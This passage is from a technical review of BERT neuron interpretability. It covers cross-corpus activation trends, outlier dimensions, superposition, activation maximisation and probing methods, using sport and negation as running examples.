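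More ratings would reduce this kind of error. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to combine several people's ratings of each explanation, and importance sampling to choose which inputs they see. These methods cut the estimated cost of a study of neurons in image models from $108,000 to $720. But more ratings cannot replace a second corpus. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends choosing the dataset carefully or confirming results on several datasets.

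### Trends that hold in all four corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for real directions by using words as stand-ins for concepts. They took the 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in each corpus. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into fifths by activation and counted how often each token occurred in each fifth. They called a trend monotonic if the count rose at every step or fell at every step. With 768 neurons, this gives 702,720 neuron-token pairs.

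Five different counts can occur in 5! = 120 orders, and only two of these are monotonic. If every order were equally likely, 2/120, or 1.7%, of the pairs would show a trend in any one corpus.

| Corpora in which the same pair has a trend | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| One specified corpus | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two specified corpora | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three specified corpora | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

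The rates for single corpora are 13 to 18 times the chance rate, so activations clearly have some relation to the words in a sentence. The final figure of 1.9% is also far above chance. The 1.7% chance rate is for one corpus, and if every order were equally likely, a pair would have a trend in the same direction in all four corpora only about once in 100 million cases.

A stricter comparison uses the rates observed in each corpus. If trends in different corpora were independent, the share of pairs with a trend in all four would be 0.270 × 0.227 × 0.296 × 0.278, or about 0.5%. The observed share is almost four times that. Some of this excess could arise because common words show trends more readily than rare ones in every corpus. The directions of the trends are better evidence. If each trend were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, only one in eight of the pairs with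 four trends would have all four in the same direction. More than four in five do, with 0.8% of all pairs rising in every corpus and 0.8% falling in every corpus.

Some global directions exist, at least for individual words, but most trends do not carry over. Only about 5% of the trends in the Wikipedia corpus have the same direction in all four corpora. Trends carry over more often between similar corpora. QNLI and the Wikipedia corpus, which both contain Wikipedia text, share more trends than any other pair, and almost all of the shared trends have the same direction. Between QNLI and the novels, about a fifth of the shared trends have opposite directions, so a word that becomes more common as a neuron's activation rises in one corpus may become less common in the other.

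Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate a global concept with neuron 275, along which the word "quick" becomes steadily less frequent. Their graph uses only the Quora corpus, so by their definitions it shows at least a dataset-level concept. The concept is global only if the trend also holds in other corpora.

### What the trends imply for "not" and for sport

The quotation mark has the most trends of any token, along 125 neurons, followed by "can" with 120 and "is" with 99. The word "not" has trends along 77 of the 768 neurons, or 10%. These counts must refer to trends that hold across corpora, because in a single corpus the average token has trends along at least 174 neurons. Across all four corpora, the average is about 15.

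Traces of the word "not" seem to be spread over many neurons rather than concentrated in one negation neuron. The count doesn't rule out a single neuron that responds much more strongly than the other 76, since a monotonic trend can be steep or almost flat. But if "not" becomes more common as one neuron's activation rises, that is no reason to call it the negation neuron when dozens of others show a trend too.

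Some of the 77 may have little to do with negation. The analysis counts occurrences, so a neuron whose activation rises with sentence length would show rising counts for "not", "that", "which" and many other common words. These three are all among the twenty words with the most trends. A neuron that separates conversation from encyclopedia prose could produce a similar pattern. Counting "not" is also only a rough measure of negation, because it leaves out "never" and "without". Minimal pairs would help rule out explanations such as sentence length and genre.

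The evidence for sport is different because it consists of patterns that annotators saw, and they saw them only in Wikipedia sentences. That would fit a local cluster of sports articles, a dataset-level direction, or a global sports direction if other themes push sport out of the top ten elsewhere. Words such as "match" and "goal" could help distinguish these possibilities, but both have other meanings, and a trend for "match" on Quora might come from questions about dating. Rare words are also harder to test. A token that occurs 100 times averages only 20 occurrences in each fifth, so random variation can easily obscure a real trend.

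### A few unusual sentences

The same sentences often appear in the top ten for many neurons. In the Quora corpus, the top-ten lists for the 768 neurons have 7,680 places but contain only 4,551 different sentences. One question about a word in a Dr. Dre song is in the top ten for 56 neurons, and another about songs similar to one by Noel Gallagher is in the top ten for 40.

These sentences are also the farthest from the rest. The most distant 1% of Quora sentences account for 48% of all the places in the top tens. This is partly a matter of geometry. The squared distance between a sentence's vector x and the average vector μ is

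‖x − μ‖² = Σ (xⱼ − μⱼ)²,

where j runs over the 768 neurons. A sentence can be very far from the average only if it has unusual activations on some neurons, and it is then a good candidate for the top or bottom of their rankings.

Outlier sentences can therefore give several neurons the same apparent meaning. The annotators found nested quotation marks in the top-activating sentences for several neurons, and film plots and equations in those for others. Neuron 221's theme on Quora, song titles in quotation marks, closely resembles the two outliers about songs, so the theme may reflect unusual questions on Quora more than what neuron 221 encodes.

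However, outliers do not explain the whole illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that it persists when they remove the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences. Most sentences in the top-ten lists appear in only one or two of them. The analysis covers only Quora, so outliers may fill a different share of the top-ten places in the other corpora.

### Outlier dimensions and word frequency

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) examines the learned scale and offset that BERT applies to each coordinate at the end of a layer. It defines an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose scale and offset are both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. The uncased BERT-base has two, neurons 308 and 381. Up to 95% of the tokens in a corpus of Wikipedia text had abnormally large activations at these positions. The positions differ in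 another release of the same model, so the numbers 308 and 381 have no significance in themselves.

BERT depends heavily on these two neurons. Setting their scales and offsets to zero in all twelve layers, which changes only 48 numbers, raised the error in predicting masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random neurons raised it to only 2.31.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of the activations on neurons 308 and 381 correlates with how often a token occurs in BERT's training text. The correlation is strong in the early layers for neuron 308, strongest in the middle layers for neuron 381, and weak in the final layers for both. Without the two neurons, BERT predicts common words more often and rare words less often.

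To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained smaller versions of BERT from scratch. For one, they replaced half the occurrences of frequent tokens with rare ones. Removing that model's worst outlier reduced its accuracy on an inference task by 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 points for a model trained on ordinary text. The altered text also made the model less accurate overall, which the researchers acknowledge may account for part of the difference.

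Newer models also have outlier dimensions, but their role may differ. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight decoders and found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in each. In most of these models, removing them made common words less likely to be predicted, the opposite of the result for BERT. They suggest the difference may come from the type of model or from how each study identified outliers.

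Word frequency could also make one neuron seem to have several meanings. Suppose a neuron's activation rises with the number of rare words in a sentence. Its top sentences on Wikipedia might be lists of foreign footballers, while in a collection of novels they might be full of invented names for fantasy kingdoms. A reader would see sport in one corpus and fantasy in the other, although the neuron responds to rare words in both. This is only a possibility for the final CLS vector, because the frequency correlations concern individual tokens and are weak in the last layers. Two outlier dimensions also cannot explain patterns that appear on most of the neurons tested.

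### Several concepts on one neuron

Polysemantic neurons could also respond to different themes in different corpora. AISafety.info, an introductory website, describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If the neuron detected a shared property such as sleekness, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets. Researchers who generated many images that activate such neurons found only cats and cars.

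The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show how this can work with two features and a single neuron. In terms of the running examples, let s be 1 if a sentence is about sport and 0 otherwise, and let n be 1 if it contains a negation and 0 otherwise. The neuron's activation is

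h = s − n.

A later step can interpret a positive activation as sport and a negative one as negation. It makes a mistake only if a sentence has both, as in "The keeper did not save the shot", where the activation is zero and both features seem to be absent. If each feature is independently present with probability p, this method recovers a share of each feature's variance equal to

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

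With p = 0.05, the method recovers about 95%, but it needs a nonlinear step that treats positive and negative activations separately. The best linear method recovers only 50%, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore works well for concepts that seldom occur together. Someone who read only the sentences that activate this neuron most would call it "sports" and miss that it also encodes negation.

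A neuron can show a different theme in each corpus even if it encodes global concepts, which raise its activation wherever they occur. Suppose sport raises a neuron's activation a great deal and cooking raises it a little. Match reports will rank highest by activation in Wikipedia, while recipes will rank highest in a corpus that contains them but no sport. A change of theme between corpora therefore doesn't rule out a global concept, because the neuron may encode more than one.

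Shi and colleagues point out that a network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough dimensions for all its features, so such neurons in BERT do not establish superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes, each neuron responds to both features, although the features do not overlap. This could realistically happen in BERT's hidden state, whose axes have little special status. Random starting values can also put two features on one neuron during training, even when other neurons are free. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much each of these mechanisms contributes in a trained model. They also consider the patterns in top sentences weak evidence for any of the mechanisms, because of the result for random directions.

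Activations on sentences outside the top ten can distinguish superposition from dataset-level concepts. If a neuron encodes sport along with other global concepts, sentences about sport should activate it more strongly than comparable sentences on other topics in every corpus, even where another theme fills the top ten. If sport is only a dataset-level concept, the difference should disappear or reverse outside Wikipedia.

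## Inputs synthesised to maximise a neuron

A neuron's top-activating sentences depend on the corpus the researcher searches. Activation maximisation needs no corpus, because it constructs an input to maximise the neuron's activation. If the neuron responds to sport, that input should relate to sport.

### Following the gradient

The researcher freezes the network's weights and starts from a random input x. The gradient of the neuron's activation a(x) is the direction in which a small change to x raises the activation fastest, and each step moves the input a little way along it:

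x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, this generally finds only a local maximum, an input that no small change can improve. A very different input might activate the neuron far more.

The method comes from research on image networks, where *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses generated images to show what the parts of GoogLeNet respond to. It suits images because a pixel can change gradually from green to red, and every value in between is a colour. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that the word "green" cannot change gradually into the word "red" in this way.

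BERT converts words into vectors, and a researcher can use the gradient to adjust these vectors to maximise a neuron, but the resulting vector need not belong to any word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, using a small network trained on image captions. The cosine similarity between an optimised vector and the nearest real word's vector averaged only 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

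### Forcing the result to be words

Poerner and colleagues obtained better results by making the method settle on real words. At each position, the input starts as a blend of the whole vocabulary, with positive weights p that add up to 1. The blend the network receives has the weights

softmax((log p + g) / τ),

where g is random noise, τ is a number called the temperature, and softmax rescales the results so that they again add up to 1. Lowering the temperature concentrates the weight on one word. Without the noise, two words with weights of 60% and 40% keep them at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the first has 98%. This is the Gumbel-softmax trick.

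The synthesised five-word inputs activated the neurons more strongly than the best five-word sequences in the captions. For one neuron, the best caption sequence was "goalie outfit throwing a ball", with an activation of 65.0, while the synthesised input "footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat" reached 75.3. A reader of the captions might have labelled this neuron "goalkeepers", but the synthesised input suggests several sports. Another neuron, which predicts the word "race", seemed to concern horse racing based on the captions, but its synthesised input also referred to motorcycles.

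Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same method to BERT with much less success. They started from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated a neuron most, so the method only had to improve on a good input. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. In many others, the activation never returned to its starting value, even when the method could change only one word.

One failure came from lowering the temperature during the search. The best word for the open position was "hands", but the procedure gave it little weight early on and could not recover it later. It ended with three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. In another case, "for" activated a neuron strongly but the words nearest to it in BERT's embedding space did not, so the gradient did not lead the search to "for". A search that fails to produce a sports sentence is therefore weak evidence that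 the neuron does not respond to sport.

### Feature textualization on 924 neurons

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) removed the requirement that the synthesised input be a word. Their method, feature textualization, gives BERT an opening CLS token, one free position and a closing token. The free position holds a weight for each of the 30,522 vocabulary entries, and gradient ascent can set these weights to any value. BERT's embedding layer turns the weights into a vector of 768 numbers, which the researchers compared with the vectors of real words.

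Baeumel and colleagues sampled 77 neurons from each of BERT's twelve layers. They chose from the 768 outputs of each layer's feed-forward step, before BERT normalises them. These outputs are different from the neurons inside that step and from the final CLS neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined. For each sampled neuron, Baeumel and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of gradient ascent and also tried every word in the vocabulary to find the one that activated it most.

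| Average over 924 neurons | Optimised input | Most activating word |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |
| Length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The word that activated a neuron most reached about 3% of the activation of the optimised input. The optimised vectors are longer by a factor of 1.3, which is small compared with the factor of 33 in activation. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

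A similarity of 0.124 is very low. For comparison, Baeumel and colleagues give the similarity of "sofa" to "couch" as 0.67 and to "unit" as 0.15. About half the vocabulary has a similarity to "sofa" of between 0.1 and 0.2. Chance alone could produce a similarity of around 0.124. If 30,000 word vectors pointed in independent random directions in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to an arbitrary vector would have a similarity to it of roughly 0.14.

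The nearest words therefore make poor labels. For neuron 225 in the first layer, they were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate", and someone looking for a sports neuron could easily pick out "skate". For neuron 225 in the twelfth layer, they were "contradictory", the name of a beetle family and "conflicting". The two related words are only weak evidence of a concept, because words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so a vector that happens to lie near one will often lie near the other.

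### What the 3% figure leaves open

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, and that explaining a neuron by a word is unfaithful to it. Their evidence is good for a narrower claim, that a word does not exhaust the neuron, because other inputs can activate it far more strongly. Whether the neuron tracks a concept in real text is a separate matter. Suppose a neuron gives these activations, which are invented:

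| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| "goalkeeper" | 1.3 |
| "tennis" | 1.2 |
| "offside" | 1.1 |
| "letter" | 0.2 |
| "bread" | −0.1 |
| Optimised vector | 42 |

The best word reaches 3% of the maximum, just as in the experiment, but a threshold of 0.6 perfectly separates the sports words from the others. To judge the label "sports", a researcher needs to know how the neuron ranks real inputs, and the optimised vector gives no information about that. Trying every vocabulary item already produces such a ranking for single words, so a researcher could easily check whether sports terms rank highest.

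Geometry also leads us to expect some shortfall. If a neuron computed only a weighted sum of its input, w · x, the best vector of a given length would point along w, and a word vector of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.14 to w would reach 14% of the maximum. Among 30,000 words in random directions, the best would reach about 14%. BERT's layers compute more than a weighted sum, which gives gradient ascent more ways to reach extreme activations, so a figure below 14% is not surprising either.

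As Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge, the optimised vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit the network's behaviour in regions where it was never trained. Their plot of the embedding space shows the optimised vectors and the words in separate regions, and unconstrained optimisation is known to cause the same problem in image networks. They suggest adding a penalty that pulls the vectors towards real words, and report that early trials made the vectors more similar to real words.

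*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) introduced a check for this problem in image networks. If a synthetic image explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. The paper compared the two, using pairs of photographs from the same class and from different classes as reference points, and found that the network processed synthetic images along largely different paths from photographs. For BERT, a researcher could compare how an optimised vector and real words activate the intermediate layers. If the activations differed greatly, the vector would be a poor guide to how the neuron behaves on text.

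The experiment also used single words without context, as Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge. This matters more for "negation" than for "sports", because "tennis" has a topic on its own, but "not" between two special tokens has nothing to negate. A neuron that responded only when "not" applies to a verb would look inactive in this experiment.

### Groups of neurons chosen by a word

Baeumel and colleagues then asked how many neurons it takes to encode a word. They chose 100 target words, 80 at random and 20 by hand to include common ones. They fed each word to BERT by itself and picked the k neurons that ranked highest. An absolute ranking used raw activations, and a relative ranking divided each activation by the highest that any word produced on that neuron. They then optimised an input to maximise the average activation of the k neurons. The table shows how often the target was the nearest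 word to the optimised input.

| Neurons in the group | Absolute ranking | Relative ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 22% | 48% |
| 250 | 36% | 67% |
| 450 | 53% | 65% |

The gap in activation also narrowed, and with 450 neurons in the relative ranking, the optimised input activated the group only 1.7 times as strongly as the target word did. For "crowd", with 250 neurons, the words nearest the optimised input were "crowd", "crowds" and "audience", although Baeumel and colleagues picked this example by hand. When the method missed the target, the nearest words were often unrelated to it or mostly symbols.

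The researchers suggest that BERT encodes words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons, and that 450 may already be too many. The upper limit has little support, because the drop from 67% to 65% is two words out of 100 and the rate for the absolute ranking was still rising at 450.

The design is also partly circular, because Baeumel and colleagues use the target word to select the neurons from which they then recover it. They concede that the design may seem circular, but they intended it to test whether feature textualization can find a word when the group does encode one. The method passes that test fairly well, but the result is much weaker evidence that the group is a natural unit in BERT.

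Averaging k neurons is equivalent to reading one direction, with a weight of 1/k on each of those neurons and 0 on the rest. When neurons are selected using a word, a larger group gives a direction closer to the word's whole pattern of activations. If the groups came from all 9,216 neurons and a word's activations were normally distributed, the cosine similarity between the absolute-ranking direction and that pattern would be about 0.11 for 10 neurons and 0.38 for 250. Recovery could therefore improve with group size even if no cluster had a special role. Repeating the experiment after randomly rotating the axes would help settle this, since directions that are not neurons might recover words equally well.

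Bäuerle and Wexler recorded a whole layer's activations on a sentence and searched for a sentence that reproduced them, rather than maximising one neuron. This worked comparatively well, especially in the early layers, though in some layers the search replaced "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues". Many activations together can evidently identify a word, or something close to it. The ten strongest of them could still be useful for identifying a broader concept. A neuron that responds to every sports term could not be used to distinguish "tennis" from "football", so it would fail this test even if the label "sports" were accurate.

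### Searches restricted to real tokens

Newer methods avoid invented vectors by changing one token of a real text at a time. In the basic version, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the gradient serves only to estimate which replacements might help. The method runs the network on a sample of them and keeps the best. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable. The method maximises

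a(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(tᵢ),

where t is a text of n tokens, H(tᵢ) is the language model's loss on token i given the tokens before it, and λ sets how much fluency matters.

The tests used single feed-forward neurons in Pythia-12B, a decoder. One neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example" and "i.e.", and the search found further triggers that are rare in any corpus, such as the misspelling "exmaple". At a typical level of fluency, the synthesised texts activated it 1 to 1.5 units more than the highest-activating examples from 500 million tokens of text. Activations above 5 almost always involved phrases about examples, but many other kinds of text produced activations up to 5, and a label based on the maximum would miss them.

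The search is not very reliable. In 60 runs from different starting points, the highest activation for this neuron varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Thompson and colleagues could also raise the values of random directions in Pythia's hidden state, so a strongly activating input is not evidence that a direction has a meaning. When they allowed only reasonably fluent text, searching a corpus worked slightly better than synthesis for these directions.

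Research in 2025 and 2026 has moved from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which are directions learned by a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active units at a time. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested 205 such features in two decoders. Among outputs of acceptable fluency, text from Thompson's method activated 95% of the features compared more strongly than the best corpus example did. Some synthesised texts revealed an error in a feature's label. Corpus examples suggested that one feature responded to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another responded mostly to the number "1", despite its published description. That description and the corpus examples misled GPT-4o, which used them to write its own test sentences.

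Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found in *ADAPT* that synthesised inputs can be both strongly activating and readable when they consist of real tokens. Three raters, one of them an author, judged synthesised texts for 60 features in Gemma 2 2B, a small decoder. For the basic token-swapping method, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645, and texts that activated a feature more strongly than the best corpus example were mostly interpretable, even when they were not fluent. The optimal inputs for BERT, by contrast, were unreadable. However, the raters saw a description of each feature and its top examples before they judged, so their ratings show that they could recognise a known pattern in the texts, which is easier than discovering one.

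Applying such a search to BERT would require a second model to measure fluency, because BERT does not predict each word from the words before it. The second model would have to split text into the same tokens as BERT. A search for inputs that maximise a supposed "sports" neuron could then start from recipes as well as match reports. If both starting points repeatedly led to text about sport, the label would no longer depend on one corpus.

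## Finding neurons for a known concept with labelled data

A researcher can also start from a concept and search for its neurons. This requires text in which annotators have labelled the concept, for example every plural noun or every sentence about sport. The researcher records BERT's activations on this text and ranks the neurons by how well they predict the labels. This method uses all of a neuron's activations, including those on sentences without the concept, whereas a list of top-activating sentences uses only the highest.

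Most of the research is about grammar, because linguists have annotated large collections of text for it. The annotations usually label single words, so these studies mostly use the hidden-state neurons of word tokens rather than the CLS vector.

### Three ways to rank neurons

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear probe and read the ranking off its weights. The probe has a list of weights θ for each label. For a word with activations h, it gives label l the probability

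P(l | h) = exp(θₗ · h) / Σₖ exp(θₖ · h),

where k runs over all the labels. Training minimises

−Σ log P(lᵢ | hᵢ) + λ₁ Σ |θ| + λ₂ Σ θ².

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The λ₁ term pushes weights to exactly zero, so few neurons remain, and the λ₂ term spreads weight over neurons that carry the same information. The neurons with the largest absolute weights rank highest.

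A weight is an imperfect measure of importance. If one neuron's activations are ten times as large as another's, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, therefore ranked neurons by how much they improve the predictions. Their probe assumes that the activations for each value v of a grammatical attribute, such as past tense, follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. For a set of neurons C, Bayes' rule gives

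p(v | h_C) = p(v) N(h_C; μ_v,C, Σ_v,C) / Σᵤ p(u) N(h_C; μ_u,C, Σ_u,C),

where u runs over all the values. The search starts with no neurons and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the log probability of the correct values on held-out words. With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of 768 neurons this way would take more than 37,000 rounds of training. The Gaussian probe needs only one, because the mean and covariance for any set of neurons are simply the matching entries of the full μ and Σ. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) likewise trains a single probe that works for any set.

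The simplest ranking uses no probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, average each neuron's activations separately for each label and add up the differences:

rⱼ = Σ |qⱼ(z) − qⱼ(z′)|,

where qⱼ(z) is the average activation of neuron j on words with label z, and the sum covers all pairs of labels. With two labels, this is just the gap between two averages. They call the method Probeless.

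Here is an invented example with three neurons, three sentences about sport and three about other subjects.

| | Sports sentences | Other sentences | Averages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4, 1, 4 | 0, 3, 0 | 3 and 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0 | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 2, −1, −1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Probeless ranks neuron 1 first, even though a threshold of 0.3 on neuron 2 separates the two groups perfectly and every threshold on neuron 1 misclassifies at least one sentence. This is because Probeless uses only the gap between the groups' mean activations, without accounting for how widely the activations vary. Welch's t-statistic divides that gap by its standard error, which gives 1.4 for neuron 1 and 6.1 for neuron 2, so it ranks neuron 2 first.

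A Gaussian probe would also choose neuron 2 first. It could even classify the sentences from neuron 3 alone, because only the sports sentences have activations close to zero. A linear probe with a strong λ₁ penalty would start with neuron 1, because when the groups are equal in size, the neuron with the largest gap is the first to get a nonzero weight. "The most important neuron for sport" therefore depends on the method, even when the data is the same.

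### How many neurons a property needs

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the linear ranking to BERT-base in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. They pooled the 9,984 neurons from its twelve layers and embedding layer, and looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons with which a retrained probe does about as well as with all of them.

| Task | Neurons selected | Accuracy with these | Accuracy with all |
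|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Semantic category, such as location or event | 400 (4%) | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 (10%) | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Detailed syntactic role | 1,500 (15%) | 92.4% | 92.2% |

Each group covers a whole set of labels, so a single part of speech may need far fewer than 400 neurons. Interjections and the word "to" needed relatively few, and plural proper names needed more. Durrani and colleagues conclude that the model uses fewer neurons for words from small, fixed classes than for nouns and adjectives. A small group of neurons might therefore be more likely for "not" than for sport, but a neuron for the word "not" would still not be a negation neuron.

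BERT was the least localised of the four models compared. Its top neurons came from every layer, and the same neurons often ranked highly for several properties. The top neurons in XLNet, a model of similar size and design, were more exclusive to one property. A high rank in BERT is therefore weak evidence that a neuron encodes only that property.

Even when a probe does well with a small group of neurons, other neurons may hold the same information. In another test, the researchers trained a probe and then set all but 20% of its inputs to zero. For part of speech, the probe's accuracy was 90% with the top-ranked neurons and 28% with random ones. For syntactic role, it was 75% and 71%. Information about syntactic role seems to be duplicated so widely that a random fifth of the neurons is nearly as informative as the top-ranked fifth.

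Torroba Hennigen and colleagues studied grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender in 36 languages, using the final layer of multilingual BERT. About 35 of the 768 neurons were enough for a typical attribute, and further neurons added little. In fastText, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector, about 10 were enough. Two neurons could largely separate the English present tense from the past.

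They preferred mutual information to accuracy as a measure because a probe can be fairly accurate without doing better than a simple guess. For Latin, the probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time on average, but always guessing the most common value would have done as well. Activations do not always follow a normal distribution, and when they don't, the probe can miss information that is present, so fewer neurons may be needed than they estimated.

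### Single units as "experts"

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) tested individual units as classifiers. For each of 1,641 concepts, they collected 100 to 1,000 positive and 100 to 1,000 negative example sentences. A unit's score for a sentence is its highest activation on any token. The units are outputs of the matrices in each block, including the wide feed-forward layer, and BERT-base has 82,944 of them by this count.

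Suau and colleagues rated each unit by its average precision and called a unit with a high score an expert. Suppose we rank five sentences by a unit's activation, and the three about football come first, second and fourth. The share of football sentences down to each of these positions is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the unit's average precision is the mean of the three, 0.92. A perfect ranking scores 1.

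The dataset has two kinds of concept. For 1,344 "sense" concepts, the positive sentences contain a keyword with a particular meaning, and the negative sentences do not contain the keyword. For 297 "homograph" concepts, both groups contain the same keyword but with different meanings. In BERT-base, 14 sense concepts had a unit that scored at least 0.997, and 17 homograph concepts had one that scored at least 0.985. These thresholds are the ones that best matched the models' performance on other language tasks, and the counts are low partly because the thresholds are very strict. Because the two thresholds differ, we can't tell from the counts which kind of concept BERT-base handles better.

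The sense concepts are a weak test of whether a unit encodes meaning. If every positive sentence contains "football" and no negative one does, a unit that only detects the word gets a perfect score, though it might not activate on "The striker scored twice". Detecting a word is not enough for the homograph concepts, and single units did much worse on them. In RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, almost all the sense concepts had a unit that scored above 0.9, while many homograph concepts had no unit that scored well.

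There is some evidence that these units respond to more than the keyword. In RoBERTa-large, the best units for "chair" as a piece of furniture overlapped most with those for "table" and "bed". The best units for "chair" as a professor's post overlapped most with those for "fellow" and "director", excluding the concept that contrasts the two meanings of "chair". Detectors for the word "chair" alone would not produce this difference, but detectors for other words that tend to appear near it might.

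A high score on such data also exaggerates how exclusively a neuron responds to the concept, because the concept is far more common in the test set than in ordinary text. Only 30% of the sentences that strongly activated the neuron in the earlier example were about sport. In a test set with equal numbers of sports sentences and others, the figure would be 89%.

### Memorisation and control tasks

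A probe can be accurate because it has learned which words go with which labels. If "striker" and "innings" appear in the training sentences for sport, a probe that recognises those words from BERT's activations will do well on new sentences that contain them, even if BERT does not represent sport as a topic.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. "Walk" might always be category 7 and "table" always category 2. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only word by word. The probe's selectivity is

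selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In Durrani and colleagues' part-of-speech experiment, selectivity was 14.5 points with all 9,984 neurons and 31.7 with the best 400. The probe with all the neurons was 96% accurate on the real task, so it got about 82% of the random labels right, compared with 64% for the smaller probe. This makes the larger probe's accuracy on the real task less impressive. The smaller probe was almost as accurate on that task and had less scope to memorise.

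Selectivity is easier to interpret as a warning than as a measurement. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve a control task by returning the label each word had in the training data and guessing the most common label for new words. Real language is harder for such a table because many words are ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and a low score may partly mean that the activations identify each word clearly.

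Researchers still use this check. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task by assigning random parts of speech to words, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends selectivity. A more direct test for sport would be to train a probe on sentences about football and cricket, then test it on sentences about rowing that share no sporting vocabulary with those sentences.

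### A good probe with a bad ranking

Researchers commonly judged a ranking by giving its top neurons to the probe that had produced it and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, drawn from nine languages, 13 attributes and layers 2, 7 and 12. They gave both the linear and the Gaussian probe seven rankings: the three described above, their reverses, and a random one.

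In almost half of the combinations, the proper rankings gave the highest accuracy, the random one came next, and the reversed ones were worst, as one would hope. In the others, one probe (sometimes the Gaussian, sometimes the linear) could beat the other even when it used a random or reversed ranking and the other used its own best ranking.

Memorisation explains part of the Gaussian probe's success. Its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in every combination once it used enough neurons, and it did especially well on parts of speech, where many words belong to small fixed classes that are easy to memorise. It failed where few informative neurons had normally distributed activations, and it was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

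Comparing the rankings with the same probe is fairer. The linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small groups of neurons, but less accurate for larger groups. Each probe also generally did better with a proper ranking than with the same ranking reversed, so all three methods find informative neurons. This doesn't show whether BERT uses those neurons, a question Antverg and Belinkov examined separately by altering them.

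One of the 13 attributes was polarity, which is whether a word form is marked as affirmative or negative. Polarity is the closest label to "negation" in these experiments, but it is a property of single words. A neuron that predicts polarity perfectly could still fail to detect the negation in "She left without paying".

### Agreement between languages and between methods

Comparing languages gives the best evidence that these rankings reflect real structure. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the neurons in layer 7 for singular and plural, once with Spanish words and once with French. The two Probeless rankings shared 70 of their top 100 neurons. Two random selections of 100 from the layer's 768 neurons would share about 13 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. A ranking that reflected only memorised Spanish words could not overlap this much with the French one.

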